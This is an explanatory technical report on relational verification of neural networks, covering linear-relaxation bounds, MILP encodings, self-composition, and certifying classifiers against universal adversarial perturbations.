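# Relational verification of neural networks: proving properties that compare several executions

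## Background: verifying one execution, and stating a property of several

Relational verification of neural networks is the branch of formal verification that proves statements about two or more executions of the same network, where an execution is one pass of an input through the network. A typical statement is that if an attacker adds the same noise pattern to every image in a set, the network still classifies at least one of them correctly, whichever pattern the attacker picks within a size limit. Testing can refute this statement by finding a pattern that makes the network misclassify every image, but it cannot prove the statement because there are infinitely many patterns to try. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof.

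Most verifiers analyze one execution at a time. Relational verifiers reuse the bounds and much of the notation from single-execution verification, so this section covers that first.

### A network and a property of one execution

A feed-forward network computes its output in a fixed sequence of layers. Banerjee, Xu and Singh, in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write such a network as a function N from n₀ input numbers to n_l output numbers, built from layers N₁, …, N_l. Each is either an affine layer or an activation layer. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix A and adds a bias vector B. Convolutions are also affine. An activation layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The input z is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron is active when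 z is positive and inactive otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Most verifiers target local robustness, which is defined for an image x₀ with a known correct class and a number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the correct class to every input x in the box ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, which contains the inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, and robustness requires a margin of at least zero against every rival, for every x in the box.

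This is a property of one execution, because running the network on a particular x and looking at the scores is enough to decide whether x violates it. The image x₀ serves only as the centre of the box, and its label is known before the analysis begins.

To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the minimum of the margin over the box is not negative. The margin is one score minus another, so it is an affine function of the last hidden layer, and its row of weights is one score's row minus the other's. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that bounding this merged row gives a better result than bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting.

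### Bounding the margin

A small network shows the method. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂  and  z₂ = x₁

y₁ = ReLU(z₁) + 0.8  and  y₂ = ReLU(z₂)

The reference input is (0, 0), the first class is correct, and ε is 1, so both input coordinates range over [−1, 1]. The margin is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.8, which equals 0.8 at the reference input.

The fastest analysis propagates intervals through the layers. The pre-activation z₁ lies in [−3, 3] and z₂ lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(z₁) lies in [0, 3] and ReLU(z₂) in [0, 1]. The smallest margin compatible with these intervals is 0 − 1 + 0.8 = −0.2. This bound is negative, so the analysis is inconclusive. The bound is also lower than necessary, because ReLU(z₂) reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1, and then z₁ is at least 1, so ReLU(z₁) cannot be 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both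 depend on x₁.

Linear relaxation keeps that dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, and lines, unlike intervals, carry the input variables along. Suppose the verifier already knows that a pre-activation z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ReLU(z) = z exactly. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and its output is 0. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u, which the literature calls unstable, needs an approximation:

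αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The choice of α matters a great deal in the relational setting.

Back-substitution then uses these lines to compute a lower bound on the margin in terms of the input. The verifier starts by writing the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, because overestimating a subtracted term makes the total smaller. This gives a linear expression in that layer's pre-activations. The verifier then substitutes the affine layer to get a linear expression in the previous layer's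 outputs, and repeats these steps until only the input variables remain. The same procedure gives the bounds l and u of a neuron deep in the network, starting from that neuron instead of the output.

In the example, ReLU(z₁) has weight +1 and takes its lower line αz₁. ReLU(z₂) has weight −1 and takes its upper line, which is (z₂ + 1)/2 because l = −1 and u = 1. So

margin ≥ αz₁ − (z₂ + 1)/2 + 0.8 = (2α − 0.5)x₁ + αx₂ + 0.3.

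A linear function reaches its minimum over a box when each coordinate is at whichever end of its range lowers the total. For coefficients a₁, a₂, …, the minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|. Here the minimum is 0.3 − |2α − 0.5| − α.

The slope α now determines whether the proof succeeds. With α = 0 the bound is −0.2, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it is −2.2, far worse. With α = 0.25 the coefficient of x₁ vanishes and the bound is 0.05, which proves the network robust at this input.

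Two influential papers proposed ways to choose α. Zhang and Weng's method, CROWN, uses a local rule that sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On larger networks in 2018, this rule gave certified perturbation sizes up to 26% above those of the best earlier method. However, it ignores the property being proved, and in the small example it selects α = 1, the worst possible value. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treated the slopes as variables and tuned them by gradient steps to make the bound on the output as high as possible. Since any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the tuning can stop at any time and the proof remains valid. The technique is now called α-CROWN, and *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which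 applies it to electricity grids, writes its bound as the maximum over α of the minimum over x of the linear expression.

Both methods are fast. CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used it to obtain a bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it also runs well on graphics processors.

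### Soundness, completeness and the price of exact answers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Every bound in the example was sound, even the useless −2.2, because the true margin lies above each of them. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of its kind. Linear relaxation alone is not complete. If the constant 0.8 in the example is changed to 0.6, the true minimum of the margin is 0.1, so the network is still robust, but the best bound over all α drops to −0.15. A sound but incomplete verifier must then return "unknown".

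A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function under linear constraints. A verifier obtains one by describing each unstable ReLU, with input z and output g, by the inequalities g ≥ 0, g ≥ z and g ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which enclose a triangle around the ReLU's graph. In the example, the LP has a minimum value of 0.05 at x = (0.5, −1), where the relaxation lets the second neuron's output be 0.75 although its true output is 0.5. This minimum equals the best value found by varying α because, as Xu and colleagues explain, building on earlier work, the slopes act as the LP's dual variables, and optimal slopes give the same answer as the LP as long as both use the same bounds l and u. In deeper networks, tuning the slopes can give a tighter result than the LP, because it also tightens l and u in the middle layers, which the LP keeps fixed.

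The second kind of problem, a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. With one such variable per unstable neuron the description of the network becomes exact. The encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives each ReLU a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 and adds the constraints

g ≥ 0, g ≥ z, g ≤ u·a, g ≤ z − l(1 − a).

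If a = 0, the first and third constraints force g = 0, the inactive case. If a = 1, the second and fourth force g = z, the active case. If a can also take fractional values between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle, so dropping the whole-number condition turns the MILP into an LP. On the example with the constant 0.8, the MILP returns the true minimum, 0.3.

The whole-number condition makes the exact answer hard to compute. An LP solver can move steadily towards the optimum, but a MILP solver has to choose between two values for each integer variable, with no gradient to follow from one to the other. In the worst case, the number of combinations it has to consider doubles with each integer variable added. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020), which describes the same encoding, notes that integer programs are NP-hard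 even when all variables are restricted to 0 and 1. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

Even a method that exploits the special structure of networks cannot be fast in general unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that deciding whether a network can reach a given set of outputs from a given set of inputs is NP-hard even with a single hidden ReLU layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is an affine function, and an LP settles the question. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, so is the number of activation patterns to check, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

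When these methods were new, the gap in speed between them was wide. Reluplex, an early complete verifier based on a logic solver, could take several hours to verify one input of a network with 300 neurons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Complete verifiers now rely on fast relaxations inside branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one.

The exact encoding is even harder to solve for several executions. Banerjee and Singh (2024) report in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that k executions of a network with n_r ReLUs need, in the worst case, on the order of n_r × k integer variables, and that solving time grows exponentially with that number. They consider the full encoding infeasible in practice even for small networks. The relational verifiers of 2023 and 2024 therefore start from linear relaxations and use few or no integer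 variables.

### Stating a property of several executions

A relational property has two parts. The input condition Φ takes k inputs X₁, …, X_k together and is either true or false of them. The output condition Ψ does the same for k outputs. The relational verification problem is to prove that

for all X₁, …, X_k: if Φ(X₁, …, X_k), then Ψ(N(X₁), …, N(X_k)),

or else to produce k inputs for which this fails. With k = 1 it reduces to the problem of the preceding pages, where Φ says that the input lies in the box and Ψ says that every margin is at least zero.

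For larger k, Banerjee and colleagues divide Φ into two kinds of conditions. Each input has its own condition, usually a box around a reference point. A cross-execution condition relates the inputs to each other, usually by bounding the difference between two inputs coordinate by coordinate: L ≤ Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ U for constant vectors L and U. Without the cross-execution condition, the k inputs would vary independently.

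Their example uses reference inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14) with ε = 6. Each input may move by up to 6 per coordinate, and the cross-execution condition requires X₁ − X₂ = (3, −3), the difference between the references. Both inputs must therefore receive the same shift, so Φ describes one universal perturbation applied to both. Without the cross-execution condition, an attacker could shift each input independently.

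The output condition can be any set of clauses joined by "and", where each clause consists of linear inequalities joined by "or". A single inequality may involve the outputs of several executions, for example to require that a house with more rooms gets at least as high a predicted price as the same house with fewer. In the illustration, Ψ holds if the first or the second perturbed input has a nonnegative margin. It can hold for every shared shift even if each margin is negative for some shifts, because the shifts that make the first margin negative may leave the second nonnegative. Local robustness has no equivalent of such a condition, because it requires each margin to be nonnegative on its own.

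### Hyperproperties and self-composition

Computer scientists had encountered the same kind of statement in ordinary programs, mainly in security. For example, a program may read a secret and print a public result that should reveal nothing about the secret. A single run cannot show whether this holds, so one has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and see whether the printed results agree.

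Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, called such requirements hyperproperties. They model an execution as a trace, which is a sequence of states, and a system as the set of its traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it when all of the system's traces belong to that set, so one can check each trace separately. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces, so whether a trace is acceptable may depend on which other traces the system has. In their example, requiring the mean response time to be below one second in each execution is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all executions to be below one second is not, because a few slow executions are tolerable if the rest are fast.

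A technique for proving some of these requirements predates the name. In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) took a program P, made a copy P′ with every variable renamed, and ran the two in sequence as one program. The comparison between two runs of P becomes a statement about one run of the combined program, namely that if the public variables agree with their renamed copies at the start, they still agree at the end. One can then attempt the proof with any standard tool for verifying single executions.

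The reduction does not cover every hyperproperty. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) singled out the k-safety hyperproperties, whose violations always show up in at most k finite traces. They proved that a system satisfies such a hyperproperty exactly when the product of k copies of the system satisfies a corresponding safety property, a trace property that forbids some finitely observable bad event. An upper limit on mean response time over all executions is not a k-safety hyperproperty, because further fast runs could always bring the average down, so no finite set of slow runs can refute it.

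The relational properties of networks belong to the class that is easier to verify. A counterexample consists of k inputs with their outputs, and it remains a counterexample whatever else the network does. The definition also uses only "for all" over the inputs, never "there exists". For temporal logics that express hyperproperties, *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes formulas without alternating quantifiers as efficient to check by self-composition, whereas complete methods for alternating formulas need a computationally demanding extra construction at each alternation.

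Some lists of hyperproperties include robustness, as *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) does, whereas this report treats local robustness as a property of one execution because it compares each output with a label known in advance. If the network must instead treat any two nearby inputs alike, wherever they lie, there is no fixed label, so the property needs two executions.

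Relational verification is easier for networks than for ordinary programs in some ways and harder in one. A feed-forward ReLU network is a loop-free list of assignments, each of which computes either a weighted sum or a maximum with zero. The example network of Banerjee, Xu and Singh has ten such assignments. Every execution runs the same assignments in the same order and terminates. When a verifier compares two copies of a network, each neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other, and the verifier doesn't need to find loop invariants or match up runs of unequal length.

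The difficulty is the number of nonlinearities. Each unstable ReLU acts as a two-way branch, and a network may have thousands of these branches, while a program fragment has a handful. With 100 unstable neurons per execution, a verifier must consider up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons for one execution and up to 2²⁰⁰ for two.

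## What checking each execution separately cannot prove

Most work on relational verification of networks has dealt with universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), which are single perturbations that cause misclassification when added to many inputs. A verifier that checks each input separately gives a valid estimate of a network's robustness to UAPs, but the estimate can be far too low, even if the verifier computes every margin exactly.

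### How attackers find universal perturbations

An ordinary adversarial perturbation is a small change computed for one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small pattern can change a classifier's answer on most natural images. The algorithm starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a set of training images. If adding v to an image doesn't change the network's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that does and adds it to v. If v now exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. These steps can undo earlier successes, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

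The team computed patterns for six ImageNet classifiers from 10,000 training images, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale that runs to about 250. They then added the patterns to 50,000 validation images not used in the computation. This changed the labels of 93.7% of the images for VGG-F, 84.0% for ResNet-152, and 77.8% for VGG-19, the lowest rate of the six. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed more than 30% of the validation labels. A pattern computed for one network also changed between 39% and 74% of the labels given by another, so an attacker does not need to know exactly which network is in use.

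Training on known patterns helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs on images carrying patterns from a pool of ten. A new pattern computed against the retrained network still changed 76.2% of the labels.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker must optimize an ordinary adversarial perturbation separately for each image. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to unseen images in real time, as *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) points out.

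An attacker who cannot see the inputs in advance has to use the same pattern on all of them. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, stays the same whatever passes in front of the camera. Banerjee and Singh cite such an attack and another that plays music to disrupt a voice assistant's wake-word detection. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that in many practical settings attackers cannot compute and apply a separate perturbation for each input in real time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a pattern and then tampers with the training data so that the pattern triggers a chosen class. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, treat size-limited patterns of this kind as universal perturbations too. Even without an attacker, a faulty scanner can distort every image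 in the same way.

Local robustness assumes a stronger attacker, who picks a separate perturbation for every input. Banerjee and colleagues consider this assumption too conservative, because such an attacker would need perfect knowledge of the inputs that the network processes. To compare the two attackers, let cᵢ(δ) be 1 if the network classifies input i correctly after the shift δ, and 0 otherwise. Then

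(1/k) Σᵢ min over δᵢ of cᵢ(δᵢ) ≤ min over δ of (1/k) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ).

The left side is the accuracy that remains when the attacker chooses each δᵢ freely, and the right side is the accuracy that remains when the attacker must use the same δ for every input. The inequality holds because an attacker with k free choices can make them all equal. So if a verifier proves local robustness for 60 of 100 images, the network keeps at least 60% accuracy on those 100 images under any shared perturbation of the same size.

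The converse fails, because a guarantee against shared perturbations does not cover an attacker who can adapt to each input, such as someone who uploads images to a content filter and can spend hours on each one. It does not even cover an attacker who prepares two patterns and chooses between them for each image. This is realistic, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained clearly different patterns for the same network just by reshuffling the training images. Whether local robustness is too pessimistic therefore depends on how people use the network and who can access its inputs.

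### Measures of damage from a shared perturbation

The k-UAP problem is to bound how many of k given inputs one shared perturbation of limited size can cause to be misclassified. For inputs X₁, …, X_k with correct labels Y₁, …, Y_k and a size limit ε, Banerjee and colleagues define the worst-case UAP accuracy as

a* = (1/k) · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of the number of i with N(Xᵢ + δ) = Yᵢ.

The quantity a* is the lowest share of the k inputs that the network still classifies correctly under any allowed shared perturbation. The weakest useful guarantee is a* ≥ 1/k, which means that no allowed shared perturbation makes the network misclassify all k inputs.

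Attacks give upper bounds on a*, and verifiers give lower bounds. If an attack finds a perturbation that leaves 14 of 20 images correctly classified, then a* is at most 70%. If a verifier proves that at least 12 images stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation, the certified UAP accuracy is 60%, and a* lies between 60% and 70%.

The worst-case Hamming distance applies the same idea to a string of digit images. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Banerjee and Singh take k images of binary digits, add one shared perturbation to all of them, and ask how far the string that the network reads can be from the true string. Each misread image adds one to the distance, so the worst-case distance is k(1 − a*). For 20 images, a certified UAP accuracy of 75% means at most 5 wrong digits. Other measures also depend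 on which digits are wrong. If the string represents a number and the measure is its absolute error, a mistake in the first digit outweighs mistakes in all the later ones combined.

All these quantities describe k particular inputs, but an attacker would use the pattern on inputs yet to come. Zeng and colleagues proved a bound for that case. Suppose the k inputs are independent random draws from the data distribution and a verifier certifies a UAP accuracy of â on them. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the network's accuracy on the whole distribution is at least â − t under every allowed perturbation, where t solves

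(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/k) ln(1/p).

At 95% confidence, the equation gives t ≈ 0.32 for 20 inputs, 0.13 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. So a certified accuracy of 80% on 20 images guarantees only about 48% on the distribution, while the same accuracy on 1,000 images guarantees about 76%.

### Two inputs that no shared perturbation can defeat together

A very small classifier shows what single-execution verification misses. Its input is one number x, and the score of class B minus the score of class A is x itself, so it answers B for positive x and A for negative x. Take the input −0.5, whose correct class is A, and the input 0.5, whose correct class is B. Under a shared shift δ between −1 and 1, their margins are

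0.5 − δ  and  0.5 + δ.

Each margin has a minimum of −0.5, the first at δ = 1 and the second at δ = −1. A single-execution verifier therefore finds that neither input is locally robust and certifies 0 of 2. These minima are exact because the network has no ReLU, so no relaxation has loosened the bounds.

However, no single δ makes both margins negative. The first is negative only when δ > 0.5, and the second only when δ < −0.5. The two inputs lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary and the shift moves both in the same direction, so at least one stays correct for every δ. At δ = 1 exactly one does, so the worst-case UAP accuracy is 50%.

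The gap can grow with more inputs. For each input i, let Fᵢ be the set of allowed perturbations that make the network misclassify it. An exact single-execution verifier determines whether each Fᵢ is empty, but the worst-case UAP accuracy depends on the largest number of these sets that share a point. Xu and Singh call a perturbation that lies in at least k of the sets a k-common perturbation. If 20 inputs have nonempty sets that do not overlap, any perturbation causes at most one misclassification, and the worst-case UAP accuracy is 95%. If all 20 sets share a point, it is 0%. The verifier returns the same 20 negative answers in both cases, so it can guarantee only 0%.

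The same thing happens in networks with ReLUs. The example of Banerjee and colleagues, with reference inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14) and ε = 6, uses a network that computes

p = ReLU(i₁ − i₂)  and  q = ReLU(−2i₁ + i₂)

from its inputs i₁ and i₂. The first reference input belongs to class 1 and has margin 2(p − q), and the second belongs to class 2 and has margin 2(q − p). An attacker can defeat either one alone. The shift (−6, 6) turns the first input into (8, 17), where p = 0 and q = 1, so its margin is −2. The shift (6, −6) turns the second into (17, 8), where p = 9 and q = 0, so its margin is −18.

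To defeat both inputs with one shift (d₁, d₂), the attacker needs q > 0 on the first, which means d₂ − 2d₁ > 17, and p > 0 on the second, which means d₁ − d₂ > 3. Adding the two inequalities gives −d₁ > 20, which is impossible because d₁ cannot go below −6. The true worst case is again 50%, but checking each input separately, even exactly, again proves only 0%.

Banerjee and Singh conclude that a verifier that is complete for properties of one execution is incomplete for relational properties if it handles each execution in isolation. A faster computer or a tighter relaxation of a single execution cannot close this gap. Trained image classifiers also show a gap. On one CIFAR-10 network, the certified UAP accuracy was 39% with a relational verifier and 17% with a single-execution verifier, although the latter was not exact.

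In the two-margin example, one can work around the problem with single-execution answers by splitting the range of δ at zero. The first margin is at least 0.5 for δ ≤ 0, and the second is at least 0.5 for δ ≥ 0, so at least one input is classified correctly for every δ. The proof works because it applies the same half of the range to both inputs. It therefore uses the relation between the executions when it combines the bounds, and a program that does this is a relational verifier. Splitting also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

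### The product network

Self-composition, which turns two runs of a program into one run of a combined program, has a direct counterpart for networks. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, built it to check a fairness property, namely that any two similar individuals receive the same class. If a layer of the original network has weight matrix W and bias b, the corresponding layer of their product network has

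weights [ W 0 ; 0 W ]  and  bias (b, b).

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The product network takes the pair (x, x′) as one input and computes both outputs. A final layer takes the absolute difference between the two predicted classes, which are 0 or 1, so the output is positive exactly when the predictions disagree. ReLUs can compute this layer too, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). For k executions, the weight matrix has k copies of W along its diagonal.

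The construction is exact, but it does not relate the copies to each other. Because of the zero blocks, no neuron in one copy feeds a neuron in another. The copies are therefore connected only by the condition on their inputs, which the verifier has to handle itself.

Many fast verifiers accept only a box of inputs, so they cannot express the condition. In the two-margin example, the first shifted input x₁ ranges over [−1.5, 0.5] and the second, x₂, over [−0.5, 1.5]. A box analysis of the product network covers the whole square of pairs, although the shared shift allows only the line x₂ − x₁ = 1. The proof fails because the square includes the corner (0.5, −0.5), where both margins are −0.5. Running a single-execution verifier on the product network this way proves no more than running it on each copy separately.

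CertiFair's verification step takes the dependency between executions into account, although Banerjee and Singh class CertiFair with the methods that ignore such dependencies completely and solve k separate problems. In this step, Khedr and Shoukry keep the condition that the two inputs be close in every feature and pass it, along with the product network, to PeregriNN. PeregriNN is a complete verifier that starts from linear relaxations and refines them until it finds a counterexample or rules one out.

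The description does fit the bound that CertiFair uses during training, which replaces the largest output difference over similar pairs with the largest difference over all pairs in the input domain. This is a valid upper bound, but it equals the network's highest output minus its lowest. Khedr and Shoukry prove that the trained network is fair if their bound on this quantity reaches zero, which is possible only for a network with constant output. Training with the bound can still produce fairer networks, and the verification step can then prove fairness for networks whose bound stays above zero.

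Banerjee and colleagues also start from a product network, which contains one copy of the network per execution. They run an existing single-execution analysis on each copy, then build on the resulting ranges by adding constraints between the copies.

### The cost of an exact answer

In principle, a MILP can compute the worst-case UAP accuracy exactly. It uses one set of variables for the shared perturbation δ, an exact encoding of each of the k copies of the network with input Xᵢ + δ, and a 0-or-1 variable for each input that indicates whether the network classifies it correctly. The solver minimises the sum of these 0-or-1 variables. The method is complete because it encodes both the network copies and the link between them without relaxation.

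The obstacle is again the number of integer variables, since the program needs one for every unstable ReLU in every execution. With 20 images and 1,000 unstable ReLUs per execution, it has 20,000 variables for the ReLUs alone.

The shared δ makes the problem harder still, because it links the executions and prevents the solver from treating them one at a time. If the inputs of two executions varied independently, the task would split into two separate problems, and the solver would never have to combine the activation patterns of one execution with those of the other.

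Exact methods are therefore limited to small problems. Khedr and Shoukry could use a complete verifier because their networks had two hidden layers, each with 20 neurons, or 30 for one dataset. Two copies of the smaller network contain 80 hidden ReLUs. Zeng and colleagues consider a full MILP encoding computationally prohibitive for networks with thousands of neurons.

Their alternative keeps integer variables out of the hidden layers. They compute linear lower bounds on the margins, then use a MILP only to count how many inputs those bounds prove correct. Each input has one 0-or-1 variable that records whether the proof succeeds, and one for each rival class to mark the rival with the smallest bound. With 20 images and 10 classes, that makes 20 × (1 + 9) = 200 integer variables, however large the network is. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case UAP accuracy, and how tight it is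 depends on the linear bounds.

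## Linking the executions through their inputs

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues published what they describe as the first certification method for universal perturbations. It leaves the single-execution analysis of the network unchanged and uses the relation between the inputs only when it combines the results. The method, which later papers call the I/O formulation, links the executions at their inputs and outputs but at none of the layers in between.

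### One perturbation in place of k

For an input Xᵢ and a rival class j, back-substitution gives a linear function that stays below the margin:

marginᵢⱼ(Xᵢ + δ) ≥ ãᵢⱼ·(Xᵢ + δ) + b̃ᵢⱼ  for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A single-execution verifier then replaces the right-hand side with its minimum over the box, ãᵢⱼ·Xᵢ + b̃ᵢⱼ − ε‖ãᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖ãᵢⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This bound is valid but no longer contains δ, so it cannot be used to determine whether two images reach their minima at the same perturbation.

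Zeng and colleagues keep the linear function and postpone the minimisation. Since Xᵢ does not change, ãᵢⱼ·Xᵢ is a constant, and merging it with b̃ᵢⱼ gives

marginᵢⱼ(Xᵢ + δ) ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ.

Every bound for every image is now a function of the same variable δ. For 20 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each and ten classes, this gives 180 linear functions of the 784 entries of δ. The team computes them with auto_LiRPA, a library that runs back-substitution on general networks, by declaring δ as the varying input and the image as a constant. Any other verifier that outputs linear bounds could be used instead.

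### A linear program for two executions

Suppose there are two inputs and only one rival class for each, so that each input has a single bound aᵢ·δ + bᵢ. Banerjee and Singh write the question of whether one perturbation can defeat both inputs as a linear program:

minimise t over t and δ, subject to

a₁·δ + b₁ ≤ t,  a₂·δ + b₂ ≤ t,  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For a given δ, the smallest t that satisfies the constraints is the larger of the two bounds. The optimum is therefore

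t* = min over δ of max(a₁·δ + b₁, a₂·δ + b₂).

If t* ≥ 0, the larger bound is at least zero for every allowed δ, which means that

a₁·δ + b₁ ≥ 0  or  a₂·δ + b₂ ≥ 0.

The LP's optimum t* is nonnegative exactly when, for every allowed δ, at least one of the two bounds is nonnegative. If t* < 0, both bounds are negative at the δ where the LP reaches its optimum. Banerjee and Singh prove this equivalence for any number of inputs, with one constraint per input. Since each margin is at least as large as its bound, t* ≥ 0 guarantees that the network classifies at least one of the two shifted inputs correctly for every allowed δ.

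The LP is exact for the given bounds but not for the network. When t* is negative, the true margins at the solver's δ may still be positive, because the bounds may lie well below them. Running the network on both inputs with that δ added shows whether the solver has found a real universal perturbation. If it hasn't, the answer is "unknown".

A single-execution verifier with the same bounds minimises each input's bound over δ separately and succeeds if either minimum is nonnegative. It computes the maximum over the inputs of the minimum over δ, whereas the LP computes the minimum over δ of the maximum over the inputs. The LP's value is never smaller, so the LP proves everything the separate checks prove.

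In the two-margin example, the bounds are the margins themselves, so the constraints are 0.5 − δ ≤ t and 0.5 + δ ≤ t. Adding them gives 1 ≤ 2t, so the optimum is t* = 0.5, attained at δ = 0, while the separate minima are both −0.5.

### Counting the misclassified inputs

The LP can only check whether a single perturbation may make the network misclassify all the inputs. To find the certified UAP accuracy, the verifier must also consider perturbations that make it misclassify only some of them.

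Verification is harder with more than two classes, because an attacker needs only one rival class to overtake the correct one on each image, and the rival can differ between images. The LP above handles one choice of rivals, so the verifier would have to solve it once for every combination. Two images with nine rivals each need 81 LPs, and 20 images need 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

Zeng and colleagues leave these choices to a MILP solver. For each image i, let mᵢ be the smallest of its bounds at the current δ. A 0-or-1 variable sᵢⱼ marks the rival class that has this smallest bound, and a 0-or-1 variable vᵢ records whether the bounds prove the image correctly classified. In a slightly rearranged form, the program is

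minimise (1/k) Σᵢ vᵢ, subject to

mᵢ ≤ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ  for every i and j,

mᵢ ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ − τ(1 − sᵢⱼ)  for every i and j,

Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1  for every i,

−τ(1 − vᵢ) ≤ mᵢ ≤ τvᵢ  for every i,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The constant τ is so large that a constraint containing −τ has no effect. The first line keeps mᵢ at or below every bound for image i. The next two make it equal to one of them, because exactly one sᵢⱼ is 1 and for that rival the term with τ vanishes. The fourth line forces vᵢ to be 1 when mᵢ is positive and 0 when mᵢ is negative. If mᵢ is exactly zero, both values are allowed, and the solver picks 0 because it is minimising. (The original version multiplies the bounds by sᵢⱼ instead of introducing mᵢ.)

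The optimum is the smallest share of images that the linear bounds prove correct under any single perturbation, so it is a certified UAP accuracy. In the two-margin example, it equals the true worst case of 50% because the example involves no relaxation.

Only the output condition needs integer variables, so their number grows with the batch size and the number of classes but not with the size of the network. The verifier can leave out any image that passes the single-execution check, because its vᵢ is 1 for every δ. Banerjee and Singh do this in their own verifier and prove that it loses no precision. Solving time can still grow exponentially with the number of remaining images, so the method is practical for large networks but not for arbitrarily large batches.

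### From a sampled batch to the input distribution

The earlier formula extends a batch result to the whole input distribution by subtracting a correction from the certified accuracy of a random batch. The formula's proof depends on a bias in the batch result that helps the verifier.

For a fixed δ, let V(δ) be the probability that the linear bounds prove a randomly drawn input correct under δ, and let V̂(δ) be the share of the batch for which they do so. On average over random batches, V̂(δ) equals V(δ). The MILP returns the minimum of V̂ over all allowed perturbations, and this minimum is at most V̂(δ) for any δ chosen in advance. Taking averages over batches gives

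E[min over δ of V̂(δ)] ≤ min over δ of V(δ).

The expected batch minimum therefore cannot exceed the population minimum. Intuitively, the solver can fit δ to the peculiarities of the images in the batch, an advantage that an attacker facing the whole distribution lacks. A single batch's minimum can still exceed the population minimum by chance, and the correction accounts for this.

Let U(δ) be the network's true accuracy on the distribution under δ, and let δ* be the perturbation that makes it lowest. Since δ* depends on the network and the distribution but not on the batch, V̂(δ*) is an average of k independent variables, each 0 or 1, with mean V(δ*). Bennett's inequality, a standard result on how far such an average can stray from its mean, gives

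P(V̂(δ*) − V(δ*) > c) ≤ exp(−(k/4)·[(1 + 4c) ln(1 + 4c) − 4c]).

The factors of 4 appear because a variable that is 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Setting the right-hand side equal to p yields the equation for the correction, here called c because t now denotes the LP's objective. The theorem of Zeng and colleagues then follows from a chain of inequalities that holds with probability at least 1 − p for every allowed δ:

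U(δ) ≥ U(δ*) ≥ V(δ*) ≥ V̂(δ*) − c ≥ min over δ of V̂(δ) − c.

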